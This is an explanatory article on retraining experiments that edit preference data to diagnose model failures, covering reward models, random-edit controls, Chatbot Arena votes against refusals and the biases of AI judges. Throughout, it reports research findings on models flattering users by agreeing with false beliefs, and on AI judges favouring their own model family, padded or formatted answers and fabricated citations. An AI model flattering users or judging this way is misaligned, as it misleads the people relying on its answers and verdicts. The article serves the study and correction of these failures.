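# Relabeling, removing and adding training data to test what causes a model's failures

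## What a retraining experiment compares

Language models learn much of their behaviour from the training data their developers choose. When a model misbehaves in a consistent way, such as by flattering its users or helping with harmful requests, the data is an obvious possible cause. In a retraining experiment, researchers edit the part of the data they suspect, train the model again, and measure whether the misbehaviour becomes rarer.

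Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. For example, a user asks a factual question and adds a wrong guess, and the model agrees with the guess. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe how this could start with the people who rate a model's answers during training. A rater may favour an answer because it feels supportive or because the rater shares the user's mistake, and in both cases the ratings reward agreement. They add that most earlier evidence for this explanation is observational and does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the training algorithm.

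Suppose a developer wants to test whether a model agrees with wrong users because raters preferred agreeing answers. The developer searches the ratings for cases where an agreeing answer beat a correcting one, edits those cases, retrains the model and gives it the same test questions. The model now agrees with wrong users on 25% of the questions, down from 40%. That drop could come from the specific edit, from chance variation between training runs, or from changing the data in any way. Even if the edit caused the drop, the raters may not have caused the original problem.

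### How ratings become behaviour

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard training process. It starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. People write some of these responses, and a second language model, called the teacher model, writes others.

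Comparisons come next. A comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a rater preferred. The rater can be a person or an AI judge, meaning a language model that does the same job. Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r. The usual fitting method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the chance that one response beats another:

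P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.85 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 70%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Solving the formula for the score lead gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds that A wins. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

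In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues analyse the idealised end point, where each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. If agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, a small β is enough to raise the rate of agreement. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the model's starting chance of agreeing, so a model that almost always or almost never agrees changes little. When they ran public reward models on prompts containing a wrong belief or unfounded pushback, agreeing answers had the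 higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, so one new training run is enough to apply an edit to the data. RLHF requires training a new reward model on the edited data and then repeating reinforcement learning. Some experiments stop after retraining the reward model, so they measure a change in its scores, which may or may not lead to a change in the language model's behaviour.

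### The effect of an edit

Call the unwanted behaviour the failure, and measure it as a rate on a fixed set of test prompts. Write F(D, s) for the failure rate of a model after training on dataset D with random seed s. The seed settles the arbitrary choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Editing D into D′ then has this effect:

effect = (average over seeds of F(D′, s)) − (average over seeds of F(D, s))

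The two training runs are identical except for the edit to the training data. A negative effect means the edit made the failure less common on the tested prompts, but its cause may remain in the model and the failure may return later.

The comparison uses averages because training is partly random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, because a second run on identical data will generally produce a different model. Its "mean influence" is the difference above with the opposite sign (full data minus reduced data). One run on each dataset gives a noisy estimate of the mean influence, and the amount of noise depends on how much results vary between runs.

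They also found that the average prediction can miss some effects of removing data. In a toy regression problem, the training point whose removal moved the average prediction most was not the one whose removal changed the whole distribution of predictions most. Removing that second point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A developer who releases a single model also has reason to care about this variability, since an edit could leave the average failure rate unchanged but make it more likely that the released model fails unusually often.

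The runs in a retraining experiment should differ only in their training data, so they need the same base model, learning rate, number of training steps, data order, test prompts and judge to score the answers. *LoRIF* (2026) gives a strict example, measuring the effect of deleting single examples from the training set of a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, one model was trained on the full data and 50 others were each trained with one example missing, all with the same starting weights and the same batches. Removing an example left its batch of eight with seven members, so later batches did not shift. Testing 50 examples this way took 2,550 training runs, which is feasible only for small models.

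Researchers cannot delete a large share of the training data and hold everything else fixed. If they delete a quarter of the data and keep the number of passes the same, the model takes fewer training steps. If they keep the number of steps the same, the model trains on each remaining example more often. A model trained on the original dataset is therefore a poor baseline on its own, and the experiment also needs a control.

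### Five edits and their controls

The experiments on language models use five kinds of edit.

| Edit | What researchers do | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | Drop the selected examples | Drop the same number at random, with training steps matched |
| Reverse | Swap the preferred and rejected labels | Swap the same number of labels at random |
| Replace | Keep the prompts, substitute other responses | Make the same kind of substitution on random prompts |
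| Balance | Equalise a feature, such as length, across preferred and rejected responses | Drop or reweight the same amount of data without regard to the feature |
| Add | Put in new examples | Put in as many new examples from the same source that have no bearing on the failure |

For the first three, researchers use a random-edit control, a retraining run in which they edit the same number of randomly chosen examples. Subtracting its effect from the targeted edit's effect leaves the part that depends on which examples they picked.

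The effect of the targeted examples can be much smaller than the raw change in score. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports the effects of deleting mathematics data used to train small language models. In one model, deleting examples at random lowered the test score from 64 to about 45 out of 200, so a targeted deletion that left 45 would not have shown that its target mattered more than other examples. The paper also reports deleting whole families of examples in two settings. Without the code traces, the models scored 135 and 160, against 129.5 and 160.5 after random deletion, so the code traces were no more important than randomly chosen examples. Without the worked examples, both scores were zero.

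Random reversal does more damage than random deletion because it adds false labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this on a public set of human comparisons, swapping labels at random before training reward models. Swapping 16% of them halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in one reward model, and swapping 33% halved it in a larger one. The correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 on clean data to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. A developer who reversed labels to stop a model from padding its answers could therefore make the padding worse through the noise alone. *SAFER* (2025) included the right comparison for both reversal and deletion. It flipped or discarded the pairs its method had identified as relevant to safety, did the same to an equal share of random pairs, and trained new reward models each time.

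Replacement is a stronger intervention still, since the new response can contain anything. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared it with deletion on the same SFT examples. They chose those examples with influence functions, which use a model's gradients to estimate how its behaviour would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. One test used OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a benchmark of harmful jailbreak prompts. The model trained on the unedited data scored 0.792 for safety. Deleting the examples with the highest influence on refusal gave 0.784, and deleting random ones gave 0.763. Rewriting the high-influence examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880, while rewriting random examples the same way gave only 0.795, so in this test the gain clearly depended on which examples were rewritten.

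In the other direction, the choice of examples barely mattered. Rewriting the high-influence examples to discourage refusal cut the score to 0.334, and rewriting random examples the same way cut it to 0.346. The first number alone would suggest that the researchers had found the examples on which the model's refusals depended. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the targeted rewriting did lower the score further, from 0.841 to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random rewriting. Replacement also needs a control in which the same writer rewrites the same prompts without changing the failure. Otherwise, a change in the writer's general style can be mistaken for a change in the one thing under study.

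Balancing a dataset and adding examples to it have similar side effects. Longer answers are often more complete, so balancing a dataset to remove its preference for length may also weaken its preference for completeness. Adding examples lengthens training and exposes the model to the habits of whoever wrote them.

### Deleting and reversing do different things

Two edits of the same examples can have very different effects, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are 100 comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, alike in every other respect, and the agreeing answer won 70 and lost 30. A Bradley–Terry reward model has only one parameter to fit here, w, which is how much higher the agreeing answer scores. The data are most probable when σ(w) = 0.7, so w = ln(70/30), about 0.85.

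Deleting 40 of the 70 comparisons that favour agreement leaves 30 on each side, so w falls to ln(30/30) = 0. Reversing the same 40 instead leaves 30 comparisons that favour agreement and 70 that oppose it, so w = ln(30/70), about −0.85. This removes the original signal and trains an opposite one of equal strength. Reversing 20 would have been enough to bring w to zero.

The last column of the table gives the resulting behaviour, calculated from the idealised RLHF formula with β = 2 and a starting model that agrees with wrong users half the time. The rows for random edits give the expected counts.

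| Data | For agreement | Against | Score lead w | Agreement after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70 | 30 | 0.85 | 84% |
| Delete 40 of the 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| Reverse 40 of the 70 | 30 | 70 | −0.85 | 16% |
| Delete 40 at random | 42 | 18 | 0.85 | 84% |
| Reverse 40 at random | 54 | 46 | 0.16 | 58% |

The original comparisons raised agreement by 34 points, from 50% to 84%. Deleting them returns the rate to 50%. Reversing them lowers it by 68 points, to 16%, but half of that drop comes from new training against agreement, which would have lowered the rate even if the original labels had not raised it. In the bottom row, reversing 40 blindly chosen labels cuts agreement from 84% to 58%, which would look like a successful diagnosis without a control.

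Each comparison in a real dataset carries many features, so deleting it also removes whatever else it taught, and reversing it teaches the opposite of all of it. Relabeling still has a larger effect than removal. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) counted how many training points must be relabeled or removed to change a single prediction of a simple classifier. On loan data, the average was 67 points with relabeling and 440 with the better of two removal methods. On a hate-speech dataset, the averages were 49 and 412. In a full-sized language model, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that deleting a set of comparisons reduced one harmful behaviour by 63%, and reversing the same set reduced it by 78%.

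### What "the data was at fault" can mean

A developer who blames a set of training examples for a failure may mean that the failure would not have occurred without them, that they are enough to produce it by themselves, or that their labels were wrong. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

Deleting examples tests whether the failure needed them. If deleting them reduces the failure more than deleting random examples does, it is fairly safe to infer that the failure needed them. If deleting them has no effect, they may still be a cause, because the failure may be overdetermined, meaning that several parts of the data would each produce it alone. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) gives the simplest case, a dataset containing the same point twice. For many kinds of model, removing one copy has no influence, while removing both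 changes the model significantly.

The sycophancy example works the same way on a larger scale. Suppose the developer bought 100 comparisons from each of two rating companies, and each set had 70 favouring agreement and 30 opposing it. The pooled data has 140 in favour and 60 against, which gives agreement a score lead of 0.85. If the developer deletes either company's data, the remaining 70 against 30 still give a lead of 0.85. By the deletion test, neither company contributed to the failure, even though their data together caused all of it.

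(This is exact only for a reward model that fits its data completely. In practice developers usually train reward models for a single pass, so halving the data would probably weaken the lead a little.)

If the developer instead reverses all of the first company's labels, the pool holds 100 comparisons on each side and the lead drops to zero. So reversing labels can fix a failure that deleting the same examples doesn't, and the two results together don't show that the failure depended on those examples. Deleting groups in combination would reveal the overdetermination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten groups allow 1,023 different deletions, each needing its own training runs.

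To find out whether a set of examples is enough to cause the failure, researchers have to train on it without the other suspected data, or add it to data they believe to be clean. Either rating company's comparisons would be enough on their own. The control is a model trained on an equal amount of unrelated data, because the starting model may already be prone to the failure and almost any further training might trigger it.

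Retraining alone cannot settle whether the labels were wrong, because that depends partly on what the raters should have preferred. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answer politely agrees, and the other rudely insists on Melbourne. A rater who picks the polite answer has made a defensible choice between two wrong answers, but the comparison still rewards agreement. Data like this can cause sycophancy even if no comparison is mislabeled.

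There is some evidence of labels that were wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked comparisons by an estimate of how strongly the preference held and found that the bottom 20% made a reward model worse on held-out comparisons. Flipping those labels and retraining improved it. This is better evidence than a drop in one failure would be, because flipping correct labels should have lowered the model's accuracy on the held-out set. But the held-out labels come from raters too. If most raters reward agreement, the minority who prefer a correction will appear to be mistaken. In the example with 70 comparisons for agreement and 30 against, a method that flags labels inconsistent with the rest would pick out the 30, and flipping them would leave a dataset in which agreeing with the user always wins.

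## Chatbot Arena: reversing votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators use the votes to rank models, and they have released large sets of the comparisons, which developers can use to train reward models. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF with this data made models less safe. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues traced the problem to votes against refusals. They reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and retrained a reward model.

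### How the method finds what voters reward

A developer who already suspects that refusals are a problem can search for them directly. Movva and colleagues wanted to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for, so they started with the responses, without the votes.

They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a list that captures how the two differ, but the individual numbers in it have no readable meaning.

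A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network made of an encoder and a decoder, then simplifies that difference. The encoder converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 features and sets most of them to zero, leaving about four active in an average comparison. The decoder approximates the original difference from those few, and training adjusts both halves to make the approximation as accurate as possible. Because so few features are active at once, the approximation is best when each feature represents a difference that recurs often, such as one response using a list where the other uses prose. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when B does.

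To name each feature, a language model reads five comparisons with high values of that feature and writes a short description of what separates the responses. Using only this description, a second model marks which response fits it better in each of 300 other comparisons. Movva and colleagues keep the feature if those marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On the Arena data, 22 of the 32 features passed.

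The votes come in at the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and α is a constant. The coefficient β estimates how the feature shifts the log-odds of winning among comparisons with the same difference in length. Refusals are usually short and Arena voters tend to favour longer answers, so without the length term β would partly reflect that preference. To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a difference in win rate between cases where A has more of the feature and cases where B does.

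Seven of the 22 features predicted Arena votes. Headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points. Refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points, and this feature was active in 16% of comparisons. Where it was strongest, one response refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters almost always chose the response that didn't refuse.

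A general dislike of being refused, whatever the request, cannot be the whole explanation for how people voted. Another feature, avoiding sexual descriptions, lowered the win rate by 14 points. This effect remained both when Movva and colleagues controlled for the refusal feature and when they dropped the 8.8% of comparisons that contained an explicit refusal. Some voters preferred the more explicit answer even when both models answered.

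### A second measurement of the same votes

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured Arena preferences using 40 traits they wrote down in advance, instead of an autoencoder. They had an AI judge mark which response in each comparison showed a trait more, then checked how often voters had picked that response. They report the result as Cohen's kappa, which in their version is twice that response's share of the votes, minus one. It runs from −1, where the response always loses, to 1, where it always wins.

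Across 10,000 Arena comparisons, refusing had a kappa of −0.75, the furthest from zero of all 40 traits. The response that refused more won about one vote in eight. The table shows this and three other kappas as shares of votes won, excluding ties, alongside figures from two research datasets: MultiPref, which has expert and non-expert raters, and PRISM, which focuses on controversial topics.

| Response that does this more | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
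| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |
| Contains less harmful information | 34% | 67% | 69% |
| Is offensive | 87% | 15% | 29% |
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | 65% | 32% | 46% |

The offensiveness figure for Arena comes from only 70 comparisons, but on three of the four traits the Arena votes lean the opposite way from both other datasets. They also go against refusals much more strongly than either dataset does. The last row shows that Arena voters favoured the answer that agreed with a mistaken user, which is relevant to the sycophancy example in the previous section.

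A kappa of −0.75 corresponds to a 75-point gap in win rate, far more than the 31 points Movva and colleagues found. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from what each method counts as a refusal. The AI judge found that the two responses differed in refusal in 7% of comparisons, while the autoencoder's feature was active in 16%, so perhaps half of the feature's comparisons contained no real refusal. If voters were indifferent in that half, a 75-point gap would shrink to roughly 37. The length control could account for some of the rest.

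The two studies used different methods, but Findeis and colleagues drew their sample from a release of 100,000 Arena comparisons, collected between June and August 2024, that Movva and colleagues also used. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the finding is an artefact of the autoencoder, but it is not evidence about Arena users in other periods. AI judges also have their own biases, although in a check on 101 comparisons, the judge matched human labels 97% of the time on whether the responses differed in refusing.

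### What happened when the votes were reversed

For the retraining experiment, Movva and colleagues ranked the Arena comparisons by the strength of the refusal feature. They swapped the labels on the top-ranked comparisons, so that the refusal counted as the preferred response, and trained a reward model on the edited data, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, as the base. They repeated this with different numbers of reversals, up to 1,000. The two Arena releases they used hold about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so even the largest edit probably changed only a small part of the data.

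They tested each reward model on *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). Each item in its safety section has one response that correctly refuses and three that comply. The reward model gets an item right if it scores the refusal highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The reward model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of the safety items right, or about 40 out of 450. This is far below chance, which means the model had learned to rank refusals low. Accuracy rose as Movva and colleagues reversed more comparisons, reaching 46.2% with 1,000 reversals. Scores on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error. The model still did poorly on safety compared with leading reward models, which get around 90% of these items right.

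### How much the rise shows

The steady rise is good evidence that these comparisons matter, because each number of reversals required its own training run and chance differences between runs would be unlikely to produce a steady rise. Movva and colleagues do not report training any of the reward models more than once, and their error bars cover only the choice of test items. The variation between runs is therefore unknown, but it would have to be enormous to produce a 37-point change.

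They also report no control with random swaps. This matters little here, because random swaps mostly weaken what a reward model has learned. They might raise a score of 8.9% towards chance, but could hardly raise it to 46.2%.

A more informative control would reverse 1,000 comparisons in which a short, plain answer lost but neither response refused. In most of the comparisons already reversed, a short, plain response now beats a longer one. A reward model could learn from this to favour short, plain text, and that alone would help it pick out the refusal among four responses. If the control raised the safety score nearly as much, the votes on refusals would not be the main cause of the improvement.

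The most serious omission is a test of deleting the votes against refusals, which would have removed them without training the opposite preference. After the votes were reversed, the score ended 21 points above chance, which suggests that the new labels taught a preference for refusals that was not in the original data. It is unknown how far the score would rise if the same comparisons were deleted instead. It might not rise much, because Arena voters also reward length, formatting and confidence, and a typical refusal has none of these. A reward model could therefore rank refusals low even if it were trained on no votes against them. In that case, the failure would have more than one sufficient cause, and reversal would have fixed it by outweighing the causes that were still in the data.

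The test also closely resembles the edit. Movva and colleagues reversed comparisons between refusing and complying, then measured how the reward model chose between refusing and complying. The benchmark used different requests, so the effect of the edit did carry over to new cases. But a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on the safety section. It could also keep its scores on the other sections, which are built around factual errors, broken instructions, wrong calculations and off-topic answers, and do not deliberately test for needless refusals. The experiment therefore does not show whether the reward model learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

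Nobody trained a chatbot with the repaired reward model. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, because Ivison and colleagues found the unedited data harmful in RLHF, but the size of that benefit is hard to predict from a benchmark score. Malik and colleagues found that using the highest-scoring reward model does not guarantee a good model after RLHF, and that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families.

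### Wrong labels and unwanted preferences

Movva and colleagues describe many Arena votes as "misaligned", which does not necessarily mean "mistaken". A vote is mistaken if it misreports the rater's own judgement, because the rater misread an answer, clicked the wrong button or believed a false claim. A vote can also report the rater's judgement accurately and still be one that the developer does not want a model to follow. The retraining result is the same in both cases, because a reward model learns only from the label, not from the reason behind it.

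The evidence mostly suggests that the votes were sincere. Careless mistakes fall on both sides and pull win rates towards 50%, but refusals lost about seven votes in eight. Arena users also write their own requests, so the voter is usually someone who wanted the content. The four examples that Movva and colleagues print are all requests for fiction. One is for a script that dwells on the bodily functions of a character who is a minor, and refusing it is easy to defend. Another is for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who appears to have eaten the other passengers. A user who wanted that story and voted for the model that wrote it did not make a mistake, and not every developer would want the request refused.

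Raters outside Chatbot Arena judged similar cases differently. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34 points. The raters were different people working under different instructions, so they could disagree without any of them being mistaken.

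Some votes may also reflect no settled preference, which makes them neither mistakes nor sincere reports. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that people often answer without holding a genuine opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the context. This probably matters more when two responses are hard to choose between than when the choice is between a story and an apology.

Movva and colleagues also recalculated the Arena ranking with the 1,000 votes reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The researchers present this as removing misaligned preferences from the evaluation. But LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* treats Arena votes as an estimate of what real users prefer. If the reversed votes were sincere, the adjusted ranking is a worse estimate of that, because it reflects a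 safety policy instead of users' preferences on those requests.

Whether the voters erred or voted sincerely also affects the remedy. If they had erred, a developer could collect several votes on each comparison and let the majority correct the mistakes. With sincere votes, the majority holds a preference that the developer does not want, and more votes would help the reward model learn it more accurately. The developer then has to ask raters a different question, or decide which requests a model should refuse and write those labels directly. Reversing the votes is a crude version of the second option. It gets cruder with more reversals, because comparisons further down the list are less clear-cut and more likely to include refusals that the voters were right to reject.

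## Replacing human labels with an AI judge's

Movva and colleagues reversed Arena votes on one feature they had already identified. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular feature can instead have an AI judge relabel every comparison, then retrain the model on the new labels. AI labels are also much cheaper than human ones. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, spent about ¥0.32 per prompt to have ChatGPT rank nine responses, and estimated that three human annotators per comparison would have cost about ¥150.

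If the failure fades after relabeling, mistakes in the human labels may have caused it. The judge's mistakes in the new labels can also make a failure fade.

### How relabeling works

The judge works from written instructions, much as a human rater does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large relabeling project in which the judges got nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, followed by up to eight similar comparisons that people had already checked. Some prompts also include an instruction to reason about both responses before scoring them.

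An AI judge's verdict can change when the two responses are swapped, so Li and colleagues had ChatGPT score each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. Other developers collect several verdicts on each comparison and keep it only if the verdicts all agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, kept comparisons with a 3–0 vote and discarded those with a 2–1 vote. Four people then labeled 50 comparisons of each kind. When the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of the unanimous cases and 57.9% of the split ones.

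Where the judge disagrees with the human label, the developer can overwrite the label, drop the comparison or give it less weight in training. A recent method for the last option comes from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*. It uses no outside judge. The model in training estimates w, the probability that a recorded label is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the probability the model itself currently gives to the recorded preference, and η is the annotator's estimated reliability, a running average of w over their labels. Training then puts weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse.

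Suppose an annotator's reliability η is 0.9 and the model gives the recorded preference a probability p of only 0.05. Then w is 0.32. Ordinary DPO would push the model towards the recorded label with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.95, while RE-PO pushes with a strength of w − p, or 0.27. Cao and colleagues describe a very low w as flipping the direction of training, but by this arithmetic the push turns against the recorded label only if η is below one half. For most annotators, RE-PO therefore weakens the push towards disputed labels rather than reversing it.

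On MultiPref, with 227 annotators, RE-PO raised a Llama 3 8B model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, from 36.7% to 41.1%. It has a weakness as a way to find out what caused a failure, because a model that already agrees with wrong users will give a low p to labels that favour corrections, and so discount the labels that could fix it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

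### Two effects in one number

Let D_human be the original dataset, D_judge the same comparisons with the judge's labels, and D_correct the same comparisons with the labels that careful raters should have given. Averaged over seeds, the change in the failure rate splits exactly:

F(D_judge) − F(D_human) = [F(D_correct) − F(D_human)] + [F(D_judge) − F(D_correct)]

A relabeling experiment measures only F(D_judge) − F(D_human). This difference is the sum of the effect of removing the human errors, F(D_correct) − F(D_human), and the effect of adding the judge's own errors, F(D_judge) − F(D_correct). Measuring the two effects separately would require D_correct, which is unavailable in any case where a judge is needed.

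A judge can be more accurate than the human raters and still add a bias they did not have. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter response, and the longer one is truly better in 500. The human raters make 200 random errors, 100 favoring the longer response and 100 favoring the shorter. The judge makes only 100 errors, but 90 of them favor the longer response.

A reward model with one parameter for quality, q, and one for length, ℓ, can fit the judge's labels exactly. Where the longer response is better, the judge gets 490 of 500 right, so q + ℓ = ln(490/10) = 3.89. Where the shorter one is better, it gets 410 right, so q − ℓ = ln(410/90) = 1.52. This makes ℓ about 1.19, so the longer of two equally good responses would win 77% of the time. With the human labels, ℓ is zero.

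The last column of the table gives the results if the developer drops the disputed comparisons instead of overwriting them, assuming that the humans and the judge err independently. The bottom row uses the idealised RLHF formula, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score. Here β = 2, and the starting model is equally likely to give the long or the short version when both are equally good. A score lead of 1.19 then makes the long version e^(2 × 1.19), or nearly 11, times as likely as the short one.

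| | Human labels | Judge's labels | Only labels on which both agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 1,000 | 1,000 | 740 |
| Errors towards the longer response | 100 | 90 | 18 |
| Errors towards the shorter response | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Score lead for length, ℓ | 0 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Long answers after RLHF | 50% | 91% | 91% |

The judge wrongly prefers the longer response less often than the humans did, but its labels show a length bias because it almost never makes the opposite error. The humans made both kinds of error, and these cancelled out. Dropping the comparisons where the judge and the humans disagree brings accuracy to 97% but leaves the length bias exactly as large, because the judge's bias now determines which human labels are kept.

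In this example relabeling creates a failure, and a developer would probably notice. A judge that favours shorter responses would be more misleading. Suppose a model pads its answers because of its SFT data, and the human comparisons favour neither longer nor shorter responses. If 90 of the judge's 100 errors favour the shorter response, ℓ becomes −1.19 and the padding fades. The developer would wrongly conclude that the raters' errors had rewarded length.

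### How large the judges' biases are

How much this matters in practice depends on the size and direction of real judges' biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026 and two from 2024 on the same comparisons in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They changed one irrelevant detail at a time, measured the share of verdicts that changed, and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

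Swapping the two responses changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for the 2024 ones. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used older models as judges (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and 55.4% of their verdicts reversed when the order changed. Random choice alone would reverse no more than 50%, so these judges were partly following position. Averaging over both orders removes the order effect, but it turns each reversed comparison into a tie, which leaves no label to train on.

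Lukassen and colleagues found the same problem in a cheaper kind of judge. They tested eight models that return only a probability for each option, at about a thirty-seventh of the cost of a 2026 language model. A developer with a million comparisons to relabel has good reason to want such a judge, but all eight were sensitive to the order of the options. For the worst model, order affected 24 verdicts in 100.

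Judges differ even in whether they prefer longer or shorter responses. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five of the 2026 language models punished it, often rejecting the better response when it was padded. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Replacing human labels with a judge's could therefore seem to cure a model's padding with one judge and cause it with another.

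Judges may also favour text from their own model family, which matters because comparison datasets often include such text. A judge might prefer those answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Yi's answers got 49.7% of the support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three judges. Across 9,312 judgments, each of the four families got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family. Controlling for human judgments of quality did not shrink this effect, but controlling for how predictable the judge found the text cut it by 61%.

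Hiding the authors' names from the judge does little to reduce this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the difference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were only modestly lenient towards models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such leniency after subtracting human scores for the same answers, with estimates within 0.04 standard deviations of zero. A developer can't assume the bias has a fixed size and has to measure it on the data at hand.

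In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of confident tone by having a language model rewrite 500 pairs of answers so that the wrong one sounded certain and the correct one hedged. They built similar tests for fabricated citations and for professional formatting, and took a length test from earlier work. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer before and after its prompt included a warning about the bias being tested.

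| What favours the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident tone | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |
| Length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Fabricated citations | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |

Confident tone seems to be a small problem for strong judges, and fabricated citations a large one. Some of the errors may reflect hard questions, because the items on tone and citations come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But the warning clearly helped with citations, so the citations must have caused a good part of the errors there. Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite effect in the 2026 judges, which became less likely to choose a better answer when it included an invented citation.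 The two teams used different questions and models, and it is hard to predict from either result how a given judge will treat citations in a given dataset.

Such cues matter most when two responses are close in quality. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3.3 70B judge with human labels on summaries and found the judge less accurate on pairs where the human raters had been less sure. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of the cheap judges, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude emotional tone and citations on the better response, which flipped even confident verdicts. A judge's errors therefore tend to be concentrated in close comparisons and to follow whatever cue is present, unlike the random errors usually used to simulate label noise.

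### Length or information?

Calling a preference for longer responses a bias assumes that the extra length is worthless. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits what a judge rewards into two parts. Desirability, which does not depend on length, covers whether a response is correct, consistent and free of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the instruction.

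They tested the split on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 both writing and judging the responses. Repeating a response three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Responses full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When they varied only how much detail they asked for, the detailed responses beat the originals and the originals beat the concise ones. A prompt asking for relevant, logical and detailed answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

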